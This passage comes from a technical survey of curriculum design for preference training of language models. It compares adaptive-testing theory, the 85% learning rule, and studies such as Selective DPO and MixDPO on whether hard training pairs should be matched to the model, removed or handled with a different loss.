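For iterative training, the most important limitation is that the data never changes. The rejected responses come from existing datasets, and the difficulty scores come from the model as it was before training. By the third stage, the model may already handle many of the pairs in the "hard" bucket but still get some from the first bucket wrong. Rescoring the remaining pairs before each stage would correct this by basing difficulty on what the model can do at that point.

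## The case for matching difficulty to the model's current level

Rescoring pairs during training leads to a different kind of curriculum, in which difficulty follows the model's current level. On this view, pairs should stay about equally hard for the model, so their absolute difficulty should rise or fall with its ability.

The theory behind matching difficulty to ability comes mostly from educational testing. In the simplest case, test designers learn most about a person's ability from a question the person has an even chance of answering correctly. The best difficulty for measuring ability is different from the best difficulty for improving it, though people often use this result as advice about what a learner should practise.

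### How an adaptive test works

An ordinary exam gives everyone the same questions, so strong candidates spend time on questions that are too easy for them and weak candidates on questions that are too hard. A computerised adaptive test works in a loop instead:

1. Start with a rough estimate of the test taker's ability.
2. Ask the question that would be most informative if the estimate were right.
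3. Update the estimate using the answer.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the estimate is precise enough or the test reaches a set length.

In an adaptive test, a correct answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one. *Optimal Testing With Easy or Difficult Items in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Eggen and Verschoor, 2004) cites earlier research in which adaptive tests needed about half as many questions as conventional tests for the same accuracy.

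Step 2 requires a definition of "informative". In the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, the success rate is p = σ(θ − b), where θ is ability and b is difficulty. Let x be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log-likelihood of the answer is then

x · log p + (1 − x) · log(1 − p)

The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), so the derivative of this expression with respect to θ simplifies to x − p, the actual result minus the expected one. This is how hard the answer pulls on the estimate of θ, and in which direction. At the true ability the pulls average out to zero. Fisher information is their variance:

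I(θ) = E[(x − p)²] = p(1 − p)

It peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5, and drops to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. When someone is almost certain to succeed, success is no news, and failure would be news but hardly ever happens. (The same expression is the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, which is why it matters for GRPO as well.)

The two-parameter model gives each question a discrimination a as well as a difficulty b. Discrimination sets how sharply the success rate rises with ability, so that p = σ(a(θ − b)) and the information becomes a² · p(1 − p). Because a is squared, a question with a = 2 that the candidate has a 90% chance of answering correctly provides 0.36 units of information, more than the 0.25 from a perfectly targeted question with a = 1.

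Guessing moves the peak. If a candidate who doesn't know the answer still succeeds with probability c, the success rate is P = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b)). Fisher information for any such curve is its squared slope divided by P(1 − P), and here it peaks at

P = (1 + √(1 + 8c)) / 4

With four options and a guessing rate of c = 0.25, the most informative question is one the candidate answers correctly about 68% of the time. It provides only 62% as much information as the best question would if guessing were impossible. A correct answer to a very hard question may just be luck, so somewhat easier questions are better evidence.

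Ranking two responses is a choice between two options, so if a model guessed evenly whenever it couldn't tell them apart, the guessing parameter c would be 0.5 and the most informative pair would be one it ranks correctly about 81% of the time. But language models don't guess evenly. They can consistently favour the rejected response, as Pythia often did, so their success rate on a pair can fall far below 50%.

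### What it costs to miss the target

Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. With n questions at the same success rate, the Rasch model therefore gives

n = 1 / (SE² · p(1 − p))

For a standard error of 0.5, this is 4 / (p(1 − p)). Linacre (2006), in *Computer Adaptive Tests (CAT), Item Selection, Standard Errors and Stopping Rules*, gives the resulting test lengths:

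| Success rate | Information per question | Questions for a standard error of 0.5 | Questions for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 16 | 100 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 17 | 105 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 20 | 120 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 25 | 157 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 45 | 278 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a test with a 20% success rate needs as many questions as one with an 80% rate. A test at 70% needs only about a fifth more questions than one at 50%, but a test at 90% needs almost three times as many, and one at 99% would need 405 instead of 16. If training followed the same curve, developers would gain little from hitting 50% exactly and a lot from avoiding pairs that the model nearly always or nearly never ranks correctly.

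Eggen and Verschoor simulated 4,000 test takers to see how deliberately choosing questions that are easier than optimal affects test length. They counted how many well-chosen questions gave the same precision as 30 random ones. With a bank of 3,000 questions, the test needed 11 when the target was 50% correct answers, 13 at 70%, 17 at 80% and 29 at 90%, close to the ratios in the table. With a more realistic bank of 300, the increase looked much smaller, from 10 questions at 50% to 16 at 90%. But that bank ran short of easy questions, and test takers with a 90% target got only 72% right.

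Eggen and Verschoor also found in simulations that a test needs more questions when it picks them by success rate alone. With the smaller bank, choosing the question whose predicted success rate was nearest to 50% took 22 questions, compared with 10 when the software also considered discrimination. This lost more than half of the saving over random selection. To make a test easier without this loss, they choose the question that would be most informative for a slightly less able person, with θ lowered by (1/a) · ln(p/(1 − p)) for a target success rate of p.

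A curriculum that selects training pairs by success rate alone has the same weakness. A model might rank a pair correctly half the time because the pair is at the edge of the model's ability, or because the label is close to random. Only discrimination separates the two cases, and most difficulty scores don't measure it.

Failing half the questions may discourage people, which gives test designers a reason unrelated to information to aim for a success rate above 50%. The evidence on this is mixed. *The impacts of computer adaptive testing from a variety of perspectives* reports a survey in which about 90% of test takers found an adaptive test difficult and about 60% felt discouraged or unsatisfied. *I will probably fail*, an experiment with 174 German secondary students, found more fear of failure and lower expectations of success with an adaptive test than with a fixed one. Dutch medical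 students in *Computer Adaptive vs. Non-adaptive Medical Progress Testing* also found the adaptive version harder, but most reported persistence and good focus.

Akhtar (2024), in *Assessing Fluid Reasoning with Computerized Adaptive Testing*, summarises a meta-analysis of 11 studies that found adaptive testing had no overall effect on motivation and anxiety. The average difference was 0.06 standard deviations, with large variation between studies. Two of the studies included deliberately easier adaptive tests, which had a small benefit of 0.22. Partly for this reason, *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA*, written for the international survey of school students, suggests a target of 62%. Targets like this exist for people's comfort, so they are not evidence about which difficulty teaches best, or a reason to make a language model's training pairs easier.

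### Adaptive tests for language models

The testing theory works on language models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used the published results of 102 models on six benchmarks to estimate every question's difficulty and discrimination. It then ran adaptive tests on saved copies of six other models from different points in their pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

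On HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense sentence completion, the software gave the earliest copies of one model very easy questions and later copies increasingly hard ones. The difficulty rose without a preset schedule because the software chose the most informative questions for each copy and the model kept improving. Advocates of matching want a training curriculum to behave this way.

The adaptive tests were also more accurate. Hofmann and colleagues measured how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on a related one, and how much its score fluctuated between neighbouring points in training. With 50 questions per benchmark, the results were as follows (lower is better in both columns):

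| Method | Average error in predicted rank | Fluctuation during training |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, scored by accuracy | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| Random questions, scored by estimated ability | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| Adaptive questions, scored by estimated ability | 8.8 | 6.5 |

Scoring by ability accounts for most of the gain in predicting ranks, and adaptive selection accounts for most of the reduction in noise.

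Adaptive selection also avoided mislabeled questions. On MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. Stronger models do no better than weaker ones on a mislabeled question, so its estimated discrimination is low and the software rarely picks it. This would be useful for preference data, where close pairs are the most likely to be mislabeled.

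However, estimating discrimination requires answers from many models. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) extend adaptive testing to open-ended responses with a continuous score, such as a rating from another language model. These responses are closer to the data used in preference training. Using 2% of the questions, their method ranked models better than random selection did at the same cost. But the method first requires running a set of models on every question, and they estimate that the savings cover this initial cost only after about 70 further evaluations. Self-generated pairs may be used for only one round, so a developer would rarely recover the cost.

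The estimates also assign the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of the 102 models answered correctly, so Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating them regularly. If training made a model more capable than those used for calibration, the estimates would not reliably rank its hardest examples.

### From measuring to teaching

Choosing the questions that give the most information has strong theoretical support as a way to measure ability. In *On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing*, Kim, Ahn and Min (2025) prove that, as the number of questions grows, no other way of choosing them makes the chance of a wrong estimate shrink faster. They mention RLHF as an application, but only for choosing which questions to ask people to learn their preferences. The proof assumes that the respondent has a single ability that does not change.

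Training is meant to change a model's ability, whereas testing leaves its weights unchanged, even when the questions match its level perfectly. A training example is useful to the extent that an update on it improves behaviour on other examples, and p(1 − p) does not measure this. Suppose a model ranks each of two pairs correctly half the time, one about refusing a disguised request for malware and the other about which of two poems is better. The Rasch model treats the pairs as equally informative, but a developer who wants a safer model would gain much more from training on the first.

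The assumption of a single ability is also doubtful. Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate scale for each of six benchmarks because one scale for all of them gave worse results. Statistical models with several dimensions also did worse, so adding dimensions doesn't readily solve the problem. If knowledge and common sense don't fit on one scale, there is little reason to expect that honesty, politeness and resistance to jailbreaks will.

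Suppose a model has an ability of 3 on politeness and −1 on jailbreaks. Its average ability is 1, so a matching rule picks pairs of difficulty 1. The model then succeeds on 88% of the politeness pairs and 12% of the jailbreak pairs. The overall average is exactly the 50% target, but neither group is near it. Separate estimates for each area would fix this in principle, but they would be least precise for rare kinds of harm, which have the fewest pairs.

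A weaker argument for matching still holds despite these objections. If a model already gets an example right every time, it has little left to correct, and if it never does, a few updates may not be enough to help. Some evidence from human learners supports this. *Testing Is More Desirable When It Is Adaptive* compares practice questions that adapt to the learner with a fixed sequence that runs from simple to complex, and finds an advantage for the adaptive questions. That comparison is similar to the choice between matching difficulty to the model and raising it on a fixed schedule.

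However, no group in the experiment received sequences chosen for other learners, so the advantage might come from the mix of questions in the adaptive condition rather than from matching the questions to each learner.

### The 85 percent rule

Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, start from learning instead of measurement. Their learner sorts examples into two categories. Each example has a true distance Δ from the boundary between them, so a large Δ means an easy example. The learner perceives this distance with random noise added, and it makes an error when the noise pushes the example across the boundary. Learning reduces the noise. If skill s is 1 divided by the noise's standard deviation, then

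error rate = F(−sΔ)

where F is the cumulative distribution of the noise.

The learner improves by gradient descent on the error rate, so the best example is the one whose error rate falls fastest as skill increases. That rate is Δ · f(sΔ), where Δ is the example's distance from the decision boundary, s is the learner's skill, and f is the density of the noise. The factor Δ favours easy examples, because an increase in skill moves them further from the boundary in units of noise. The factor f(sΔ) favours hard ones, because noise rarely changes the answer on examples far from the boundary. For Gaussian noise the product peaks at sΔ = 1, where accuracy is 84%, or roughly 85%.

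The same formula gives the cost of other success rates, and the result looks quite different from the cost in measurement:

| Success rate | Information for measuring (Rasch), as a share of the maximum | Speed of learning (Wilson and colleagues), as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 60% | 96% | 40% |
| 70% | 84% | 75% |
| 80% | 64% | 97% |
| 85% | 51% | 100% |
| 90% | 36% | 93% |
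| 95% | 19% | 70% |

A 50% success rate is the best for measuring ability in the Rasch model but the worst for learning in the model of Wilson and colleagues. The results differ because ability has a different effect in each model. In the Rasch model, more ability raises the chance of success on every question, whereas in the model of Wilson and colleagues, the learner gets an example on the decision boundary (Δ = 0) right half the time, however skilled it becomes.

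When the two responses in a preference pair are almost equal, more skill may not help the model rank them. A pair with a 50% success rate may therefore be very useful or useless, depending on whether more skill would help. The learning model seems to describe pairs of similar quality better, which favors training on pairs that the language model ranks correctly most of the time.

In this model the optimal success rate stays constant as the learner improves, so the optimal Δ shrinks in proportion to 1/s. Examples should therefore get harder in absolute terms while staying equally hard relative to the learner's skill. With Gaussian noise, skill grows with the square root of training time if the error rate is held constant. If the difficulty of the examples is held constant instead, skill grows exponentially more slowly, no faster than the square root of the logarithm of time.

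That comparison mostly supports raising absolute difficulty, which hardly anyone disputes. The exact target matters much less. A learner held at 70% learns at three-quarters of the best speed and, because of the square root, ends a long run with about 87% of the skill it would have reached at that best speed.

Wilson and colleagues tested the rule on small systems. One was a network with a single hidden layer of 50 units, which learned to sort images of handwritten digits into odd and even, or into low and high. They held its training error at fixed levels between 5% and 30%. Test accuracy was highest at or near 15%, about 10 points higher than at the worst error level. To control the error rate, they measured each image's difficulty with a second network they had already trained almost to perfection. Alignment developers don't have a near-perfect judge of the behaviour they are trying to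 teach.

The 85% figure also depends on the assumptions. With heavier-tailed noise, the optimum falls to 82% for Laplacian noise or 75% for Cauchy noise. The theory assumes two categories, correct labels and training on one example at a time. With larger batches and fast learning, Wilson and colleagues suspect that mixing in harder examples may be best. A learner that remembered every example and applied Bayes' rule exactly would learn the same thing from a given set of examples in any order.

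DPO also minimises a logistic loss, not the error rate. Applying the same derivation to a loss of −log σ(sΔ) gives a learning speed of Δ · σ(−sΔ), which peaks at a success rate of about 78%. The factor σ(−sΔ) corresponds to the DPO weight, which on its own keeps rising as pairs get harder, so the peak comes entirely from the factor Δ. Including Δ depends on the assumption that skill works by scaling up true differences between examples. Nobody has shown that preference training works this way in a large language model, so neither 78% nor 85% is an established target. The conclusion that pairs the model ranks correctly only half the time are a poor default for teaching seems more likely to carry over.

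### Training by estimated ability

Lalor and Yu (2020), in *Dynamic Data Selection for Curriculum Learning via Ability Estimation*, used item response theory to choose training data. They trained a collection of small networks on partly corrupted data, so that some were much better than others. They then estimated each example's difficulty from the networks' right and wrong answers. Before each pass through the data, they tested the main model on about 1,000 examples to estimate its ability on the same scale, then trained it on every example whose difficulty was no higher than that estimate. If the model's estimated ability fell, they removed the examples that were now too hard.

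This method limits difficulty more than it matches difficulty to the model's level. Under the Rasch model, it admits every example that the model being trained has at least a 50% chance of getting right, including those it almost always gets right. The average success rate is therefore well above 50%, and the method resembles leaving out the hardest examples as much as it resembles adaptive testing.

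They tried it on six language classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. The most useful comparison is with the fixed square-root schedule that Staged-Competence later borrowed, run with the same difficulty estimates. With an LSTM, an older kind of network that they trained from scratch, measuring ability did better on five of the six tasks and was ahead by 0.7 points on average across all six. With BERT, which was already pretrained on a large body of text, it did better on only two, and the fixed schedule was ahead by 1.1 points on average. Preference training also starts from a pretrained model, so the BERT result is more relevant.

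Measuring difficulty well helped more consistently than measuring the model's ability did. Many earlier curricula measured difficulty by sentence length, which had almost no correlation with the estimated difficulties on most of the tasks. When Lalor and Yu kept the schedule fixed and replaced sentence length with the estimates, accuracy rose in 23 of 24 comparisons.

The successor to this method, by Meng, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Psychology-Based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning*, keeps the same selection rule but estimates difficulty from a more varied set of pretrained models. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same six tasks, using three pretrained models of 86 to 220 million parameters:

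| Model | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, selection by ability | Training time, ordinary fine-tuning | Training time, selection by ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 | 90.03% | 90.95% | 179 minutes | 97 minutes |
| T5 | 87.43% | 88.29% | 372 minutes | 193 minutes |
| GPT-2 | 82.77% | 83.74% | 230 minutes | 124 minutes |

Accuracy rose by about one point, and training time fell by nearly half. The training times exclude the time spent estimating difficulty, which Meng and colleagues treat as a one-time step because the estimates can be reused in later runs on the same data. That reasoning doesn't hold when a model generates new pairs each round.

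They also found that the rule can get stuck. A model that starts with low ability gets very little data, so it may not improve, and then it continues to get very little data. Their solution is to raise the ability estimate by 0.1 whenever it hasn't improved for two passes, which lets in slightly harder examples than the model seems ready for. A fixed schedule makes this kind of increase automatically.

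All of these experiments use classification tasks with fixed examples and known answers, and they measure accuracy on similar test data. They provide some evidence that matching examples to the model's ability saves computation, but none about preference pairs, attacks or later fine-tuning.

### Measuring success on preference pairs

Applying matching to iterative preference training requires a definition of success on a pair. The implicit margin m seems a natural measure, since σ(m) is the probability of the correct ranking when the trained model serves as its own reward model, but each new reference model resets every margin to zero, so all pairs appear perfectly matched at the start of a round.

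Keeping the original model as the reference would avoid the reset but introduce a different error, because the margin measures how far the model's preference has moved from the reference model's. If the original model already ranked a pair correctly, that preference may have moved very little, and the small margin would make the pair look hard.

The developer could instead check which response the model gives the higher probability. This gives a yes or no for each pair instead of a success rate, and it favours short responses. The developer could also ask the model to judge the pair several times, but Xu and colleagues found that small models are poor judges. Sampling new responses to the prompt and counting the good ones is more reliable when a checker exists, but it measures the difficulty of the prompt rather than the pair.

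The experiments with self-generated negatives mostly avoid the problem by not measuring the model's ability. Xu and colleagues' requested scores and APASI's replacement rates both follow a schedule fixed in advance, so their results can't show whether a schedule that responded to the model would have done better. A direct test would take two models of different ability, choose a sequence of training pairs to suit each, and train copies of both models on both sequences. If matching matters, each model should learn more from the sequence chosen for it.

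## The case for leaving the hardest examples out

Matching difficulty to a model's ability means holding some pairs back until the model is ready for them. A more drastic view is that some pairs are too hard for the model to learn at all, and that developers should delete them. On this view, most of the benefit people credit to easy-to-hard ordering comes from leaving out the hard pairs. A curriculum may look good halfway through only because the model hasn't trained on those pairs yet.

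### Selective DPO

The main evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who call their method Selective DPO. They first measured the order in which a model learns held-out pairs, using each pair's "learned step", the training step after which its implicit margin stays above 0.4. With their β of 0.01, a margin of 0.4 is a shift of 40 in the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. Finding the learned step requires testing the model after every update, so they use validation loss instead, which takes less compute. The two measures rank pairs similarly, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 on four models.

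The method has three steps:

1. Split the data into random halves and train one model on each half with DPO. Repeat this three times, which gives six models.
2. Score each pair by its average loss under the three models that did not train on it.
3. Keep the pairs with the lowest loss and train a fresh copy of the starting model on them, from easy to hard. For UltraFeedback, this means keeping half the data.

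Training six models on half the data each takes about as much compute as three ordinary runs. With self-generated pairs, a developer would have to repeat this training every round.

Step 3 both selects and orders the pairs, so Gao and colleagues also tested selection and ordering separately, on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When a model trained on all the pairs from easy to hard, its performance declined once it reached the hard ones. When it trained only on the easy pairs, shuffling them worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs. On UltraFeedback, including the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%, as judged by the reward model ArmoRM.

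They then compared the full method with standard DPO on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard (another collection of open-ended requests) and GSM8K (the set of school mathematics problems). GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses for the first two, while GSM8K needs no judge.

| Test | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
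| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 10.4% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 30.4% | 14.5% | 54.8% | 48.8% |

The paper's headline gain of 9 to 16% is a rise in raw win rate, in percentage points. Adjusting for length cuts it to 7 to 12 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. They also took the DPO win rates from an earlier paper instead of running that baseline. In the same comparison, WPO, a weighted variant of DPO, reached length-controlled win rates of 24.4% and 23.1%, so a different loss function can produce most of the gain.

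On all four models, training without the hardest pairs gave lower accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, than standard DPO did, and on Mistral it halved accuracy. Gao and colleagues give two reasons. Mathematical pairs tend to be hard, so the filter removes many of them, and the trained model often gave the right answer in a chatty format that the scoring software rejects. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought Mistral back up to 28.6%, so at least some of the hard pairs helped the model learn or retain something useful.

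### Testing other explanations

Hard pairs might do harm for reasons unrelated to capacity. Gao and colleagues tested three such explanations on Mistral-7B, using an Argilla dataset of about 7,000 pairs with cleaner labels than UltraFeedback's.

Performance still dropped when the chosen and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of pairs were swapped, so it is unlikely that most of these labels were backward. But the test can't detect a smaller share of wrong labels. If 30% are wrong, swapping every pair makes 70% wrong, and if half are wrong, half are still wrong after the swap.

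A finer test on UltraFeedback swapped the labels only on pairs where ArmoRM scored the rejected response higher. This raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 15.4% on Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% on Llama, far less than filtering did. The result is better evidence against label noise as the explanation for filtering's gains, although a reward model is least reliable on close pairs, where wrong labels are most likely.

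A model that moves from easy pairs to hard ones might forget what it learned first. To prevent this, the researchers filled part of every batch with randomly chosen pairs so that the model kept training on both kinds, but it did no better. An abrupt change in the data is therefore unlikely to explain the poor result, but hard pairs could push the model in a bad direction even when mixed with easy ones.

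Neither a higher nor a lower learning rate removed or delayed the decline, as one might have if hard pairs needed larger or smaller updates. This test varied only the size of the updates, so DPO may still be the wrong loss for these pairs.

The evidence for a capacity limit is that the share of the Argilla data that gave the best results rose with model size, from 64% for a Qwen-2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Label noise alone doesn't easily explain this, since a reversed label is wrong whatever the model's size, but larger models might be less affected by bad labels. The shares also come from curves fitted to ten runs per size, with ArmoRM as the only judge.

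In a further test, a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with the 3-billion-parameter model's difficulty ranking than with its own. This fits the idea that difficulty depends partly on the model, but it also shows that a smaller model's ranking is a usable approximation.

### What the hardest pairs look like

Gao and colleagues printed three pairs from each of three difficulty levels in the Argilla data. In the easiest pairs, the preferred answer is plain and correct, while the rejected one is full of giggles and stage directions. The pairs near the 60% mark, where Mistral's performance began to decline, are labeled correctly but take real skill to answer. One requires adding an eight-digit number to a fifteen-digit number, and another requires translating from Japanese into Filipino.

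Gao and colleagues concede that two of the three hardest pairs are mislabeled. In one, the prompt asks only for punctuation. The chosen response adds the punctuation and then a long description of a ferry route, while the rejected response is just the punctuated line. In the other, the chosen response to a multiple-choice question is gushing chatter, and the rejected response is "Yes."

In these two pairs, the chosen response has the kind of fault that marks a rejected response elsewhere in the dataset. A model trained on the rest of the data would therefore rank them the other way round, giving them a high validation loss. So a high loss can mean that a pair contradicts the rest of the dataset or that it is too hard for the model. The printed examples suggest that the model's limited skill explains more of the high losses near the cutoff and bad labels explain more at the extreme, but nine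 examples are too few to establish the proportions.

In iterative training, a developer should discard a mislabeled pair for good but bring back a demanding one when the model has improved. The developer can't tell them apart using validation loss from a single model. Comparing models of different sizes could help, since a demanding pair should get easier as models grow, while a mislabeled one should stay hard.

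A near-tie differs from a backward label because neither answer is clearly right. Pang and colleagues trained models on sets of 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same rating. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% to 2.7% when both responses were good and to 2.9% when both were poor. Mistral-7B's rose from 2.4% to 4.2% and 3.3%, respectively. In these small runs, training on arbitrarily labeled pairs mostly wasted time and did little damage.

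### Hard prompts in self-play training

The data in these experiments came from other models. Xiao and colleagues studied pairs that the model generates itself, though they varied the difficulty of the prompt and not of the pair. They trained each model on the hardest quarter of the UltraFeedback prompts, then on equal numbers drawn from the other three quarters. The win rates are length-controlled, from AlpacaEval 2, and the last column averages three random draws:

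| Starting model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

The hard prompts improved every model, but they improved two of them less than the easier prompts did. Adding the hard prompts to the rest of the data took up training time and made the final result slightly worse for those two models.

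Xiao and colleagues tried several remedies on Tulu, which reached 34.4% when it trained on all the prompts in random order. Ordering the prompts from easy to hard gave 33.8%. They also thought the model's best attempt at a hard prompt might be too poor to serve as the chosen response, so they picked the best of 20 samples instead of five. This gave 33.2% or 33.6%, depending on how many prompts they treated this way. Using chosen responses from a 70-billion-parameter model gave 34.4% in one setting and 26.1% in another.

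Keeping only the easiest 30% of prompts gave 38.9%, compared with 33.5% for a random 30%, so the benefit doesn't come from simply using less data. The gain also appeared with two other reward models. However, the researchers chose the 30% figure by trying several shares on AlpacaEval 2 and then reported results on the same benchmark, which probably inflates the gain. On Arena-Hard, the gain over the full dataset was only 1.3 points for Tulu and 1.9 for Mistral.

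Xiao and colleagues attribute these results to limited capacity, but a strict limit doesn't fit them well. If only the hardest prompts were too hard for the model, performance should level off once they were removed. Instead, it improved with each easier quarter of the prompts, and the best share excluded many prompts of ordinary difficulty. Easy prompts may help because they give the reward model clearer good responses to choose from, or because they resemble the benchmark's questions.

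"Capacity" must also mean more than size. Tulu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct come from the same family and both have 8 billion parameters. They differ in their post-training, and the gap was about five points for one and half a point for the other. If further training can close the gap, a prompt that is useless in the first round may be useful in the third, and a developer who filters only at the start would not discover this. Xiao and colleagues ran only one round, so they did not test this possibility.

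### Keeping the hard pairs but changing the loss

Pang and colleagues accept that hard pairs do harm under DPO. When they trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, pairs with a narrower rating gap produced a worse model. But they blame the loss function, because DPO on two similar responses can cause likelihood displacement even when the chosen response is worth imitating.

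Their method, MixDPO, therefore uses two losses. It first applies DPO to the pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, from the widest gap to the narrowest. For the remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of UltraFeedback, it discards the rejected responses and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen ones. This second stage can only raise the chosen response's probability, so a near-tie no longer matters much.

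With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the results for Llama-3-8B were:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 and worst on Arena-Hard, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement is too strong. On Mistral-7B, it led on AlpacaEval 2 by a smaller margin and scored about the same as the other two methods on Arena-Hard.

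The row for Selective DPO may be more important, because its raw win rate is nearly double DPO's but the advantage disappears once the benchmark adjusts for length. The same happened on Mistral, where the length-controlled rate was 3.9%, against 5.1% for DPO. Gao and colleagues had found clear length-controlled gains on both models with a different judge. Much of the benefit from removing hard pairs may therefore come from judges preferring longer responses, and how much depends on the judge.

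A test by Pang and colleagues bears on whether MixDPO benefits from the hard pairs in particular or would benefit from a final stage of imitation on any pairs. They swapped the hardest tenth of the data with the next-hardest tenth, so that the hardest pairs were used for DPO and the next-hardest for imitation. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%, below standard DPO. Imitating just any set of chosen responses is evidently not enough. But the swap changed both stages at once, so the drop could mean that DPO on the hardest pairs does damage, that imitating them helps, or both.

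Imitation also helps only in small amounts. Raising the threshold to a gap of 1.5, which sends about half the data to the second stage, reduced the length-controlled win rate to 3.8%, about where the model started. So the method makes roughly the hardest tenth of the data useful, much less than the half that Selective DPO discards.

Developers can also change the weights of pairs without removing any. *DA-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing hallucination in vision-language models, gives easy pairs less weight because models overfit to them. This worked better than deleting the easiest 10%, 25% or 50%, which the paper attributes to the loss of variety from removing whole examples. Selective DPO removes hard examples rather than easy ones, but it could lose variety in the same way, and the fall in mathematics suggests it does.

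### Measures of difficulty that disagree

The most direct challenge to leaving hard pairs out comes from Qi and colleagues, who keep the hardest tenth and discard the rest. They used DPO to train a Tulu model on tenths of four datasets, and compared length-controlled win rates:

| Training data | SHP | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 17.8% | 18.1% | 18.4% | 18.7% |
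| Random tenth | 16.6% | 19.6% | 17.5% | 18.6% |
| Hardest tenth, by implicit margin | 17.9% | 20.6% | 18.4% | 19.9% |
| Tenth chosen by Selective DPO | 16.6% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 18.1% |

Training on the hardest tenth of the data beat training on the tenth chosen by Selective DPO on every dataset, by 1.3 to 3.1 points. Most of these differences are not much larger than the sampling error, but all are in the same direction. Still, testing Selective DPO on a tenth of the data is unfair. Gao and colleagues recommend using about half of UltraFeedback, and found that a much smaller share limits the model to trivial examples. A random tenth also came within about 1.3 points of the full data, so this setup is a weak test of any selection method.

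Qi and colleagues justify their choice by arguing that a small margin produces a large gradient. That holds for the model that computed the margin, but they train a different model, and at the start of training every pair has a margin of zero and the same weight.

The two groups also measure different things, as do most others in this debate:

| Measure | A hard example is one where | Used by | What the researchers do with it |
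|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | models trained on the rest of the data tend to favour the rejected response | Gao and colleagues | Remove it |
| Mean reward | the model's own answers score badly | Xiao and colleagues | Remove it |
| Rating gap | the two responses have similar ratings | Pang and colleagues | Imitate the chosen response |
| Implicit margin of an aligned model | a separate, already aligned model hardly favours the chosen response, or favours the rejected one | Qi and colleagues | Keep it and drop the rest |
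| Embedding score | the model's own answer resembles the unsafe response | Kumar and colleagues | Train on it last |

These measures of difficulty agree only partly. Gao and colleagues sorted pairs into three levels by validation loss and found that response length, reward-model margins and GPT-4's rating gaps differed little between levels. Pang and colleagues did find a clear correlation between rating gaps and validation loss, but they also found that paired responses with similar ratings tended to be further apart in embedding space, the reverse of what one would expect.

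*Less is More* (2025) helps explain the pattern. It finds only a weak correlation between implicit margins and margins from an external reward model, so a DPO-trained model may confidently separate a pair that the reward model ranks the other way. However, implicit margins from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters agreed strongly with each other. The same pairs seem to be hard for different language models, and this difficulty differs from how close the pairs are judged to be in quality.

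MixDPO's results don't show that rating gaps are a better measure of difficulty than the alternatives. The method scored 14.4% with rating gaps, 8.8% with embedding distance and 7.1% with reward-model margins, but the last two runs used a tenth of the learning rate used for rating gaps.

Combining two measures may be more useful than choosing between them. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) notes that earlier research recommends both pairs with a large external margin and pairs with a small implicit one, and that these recommendations often conflict. It proposes selecting pairs by the difference between the two margins, which favors pairs where a reward model scores one response clearly higher but the language model doesn't yet reflect that preference. Such pairs are clearly labeled, and hard only because the model hasn't learned them yet. This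 approach would exclude pairs the model has already mastered and most near-ties. It still depends on the reward model being right, and the paper gives examples where it isn't.

### Why safety curricula can still work

These results seem to conflict with those of Kumar and colleagues, whose Staged-Competence curriculum kept its hard pairs and produced models that resisted attacks better. The results differ partly because the experiments test different behaviour. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how much a judge likes a response to an ordinary request, and a model can score higher on them without becoming safer.

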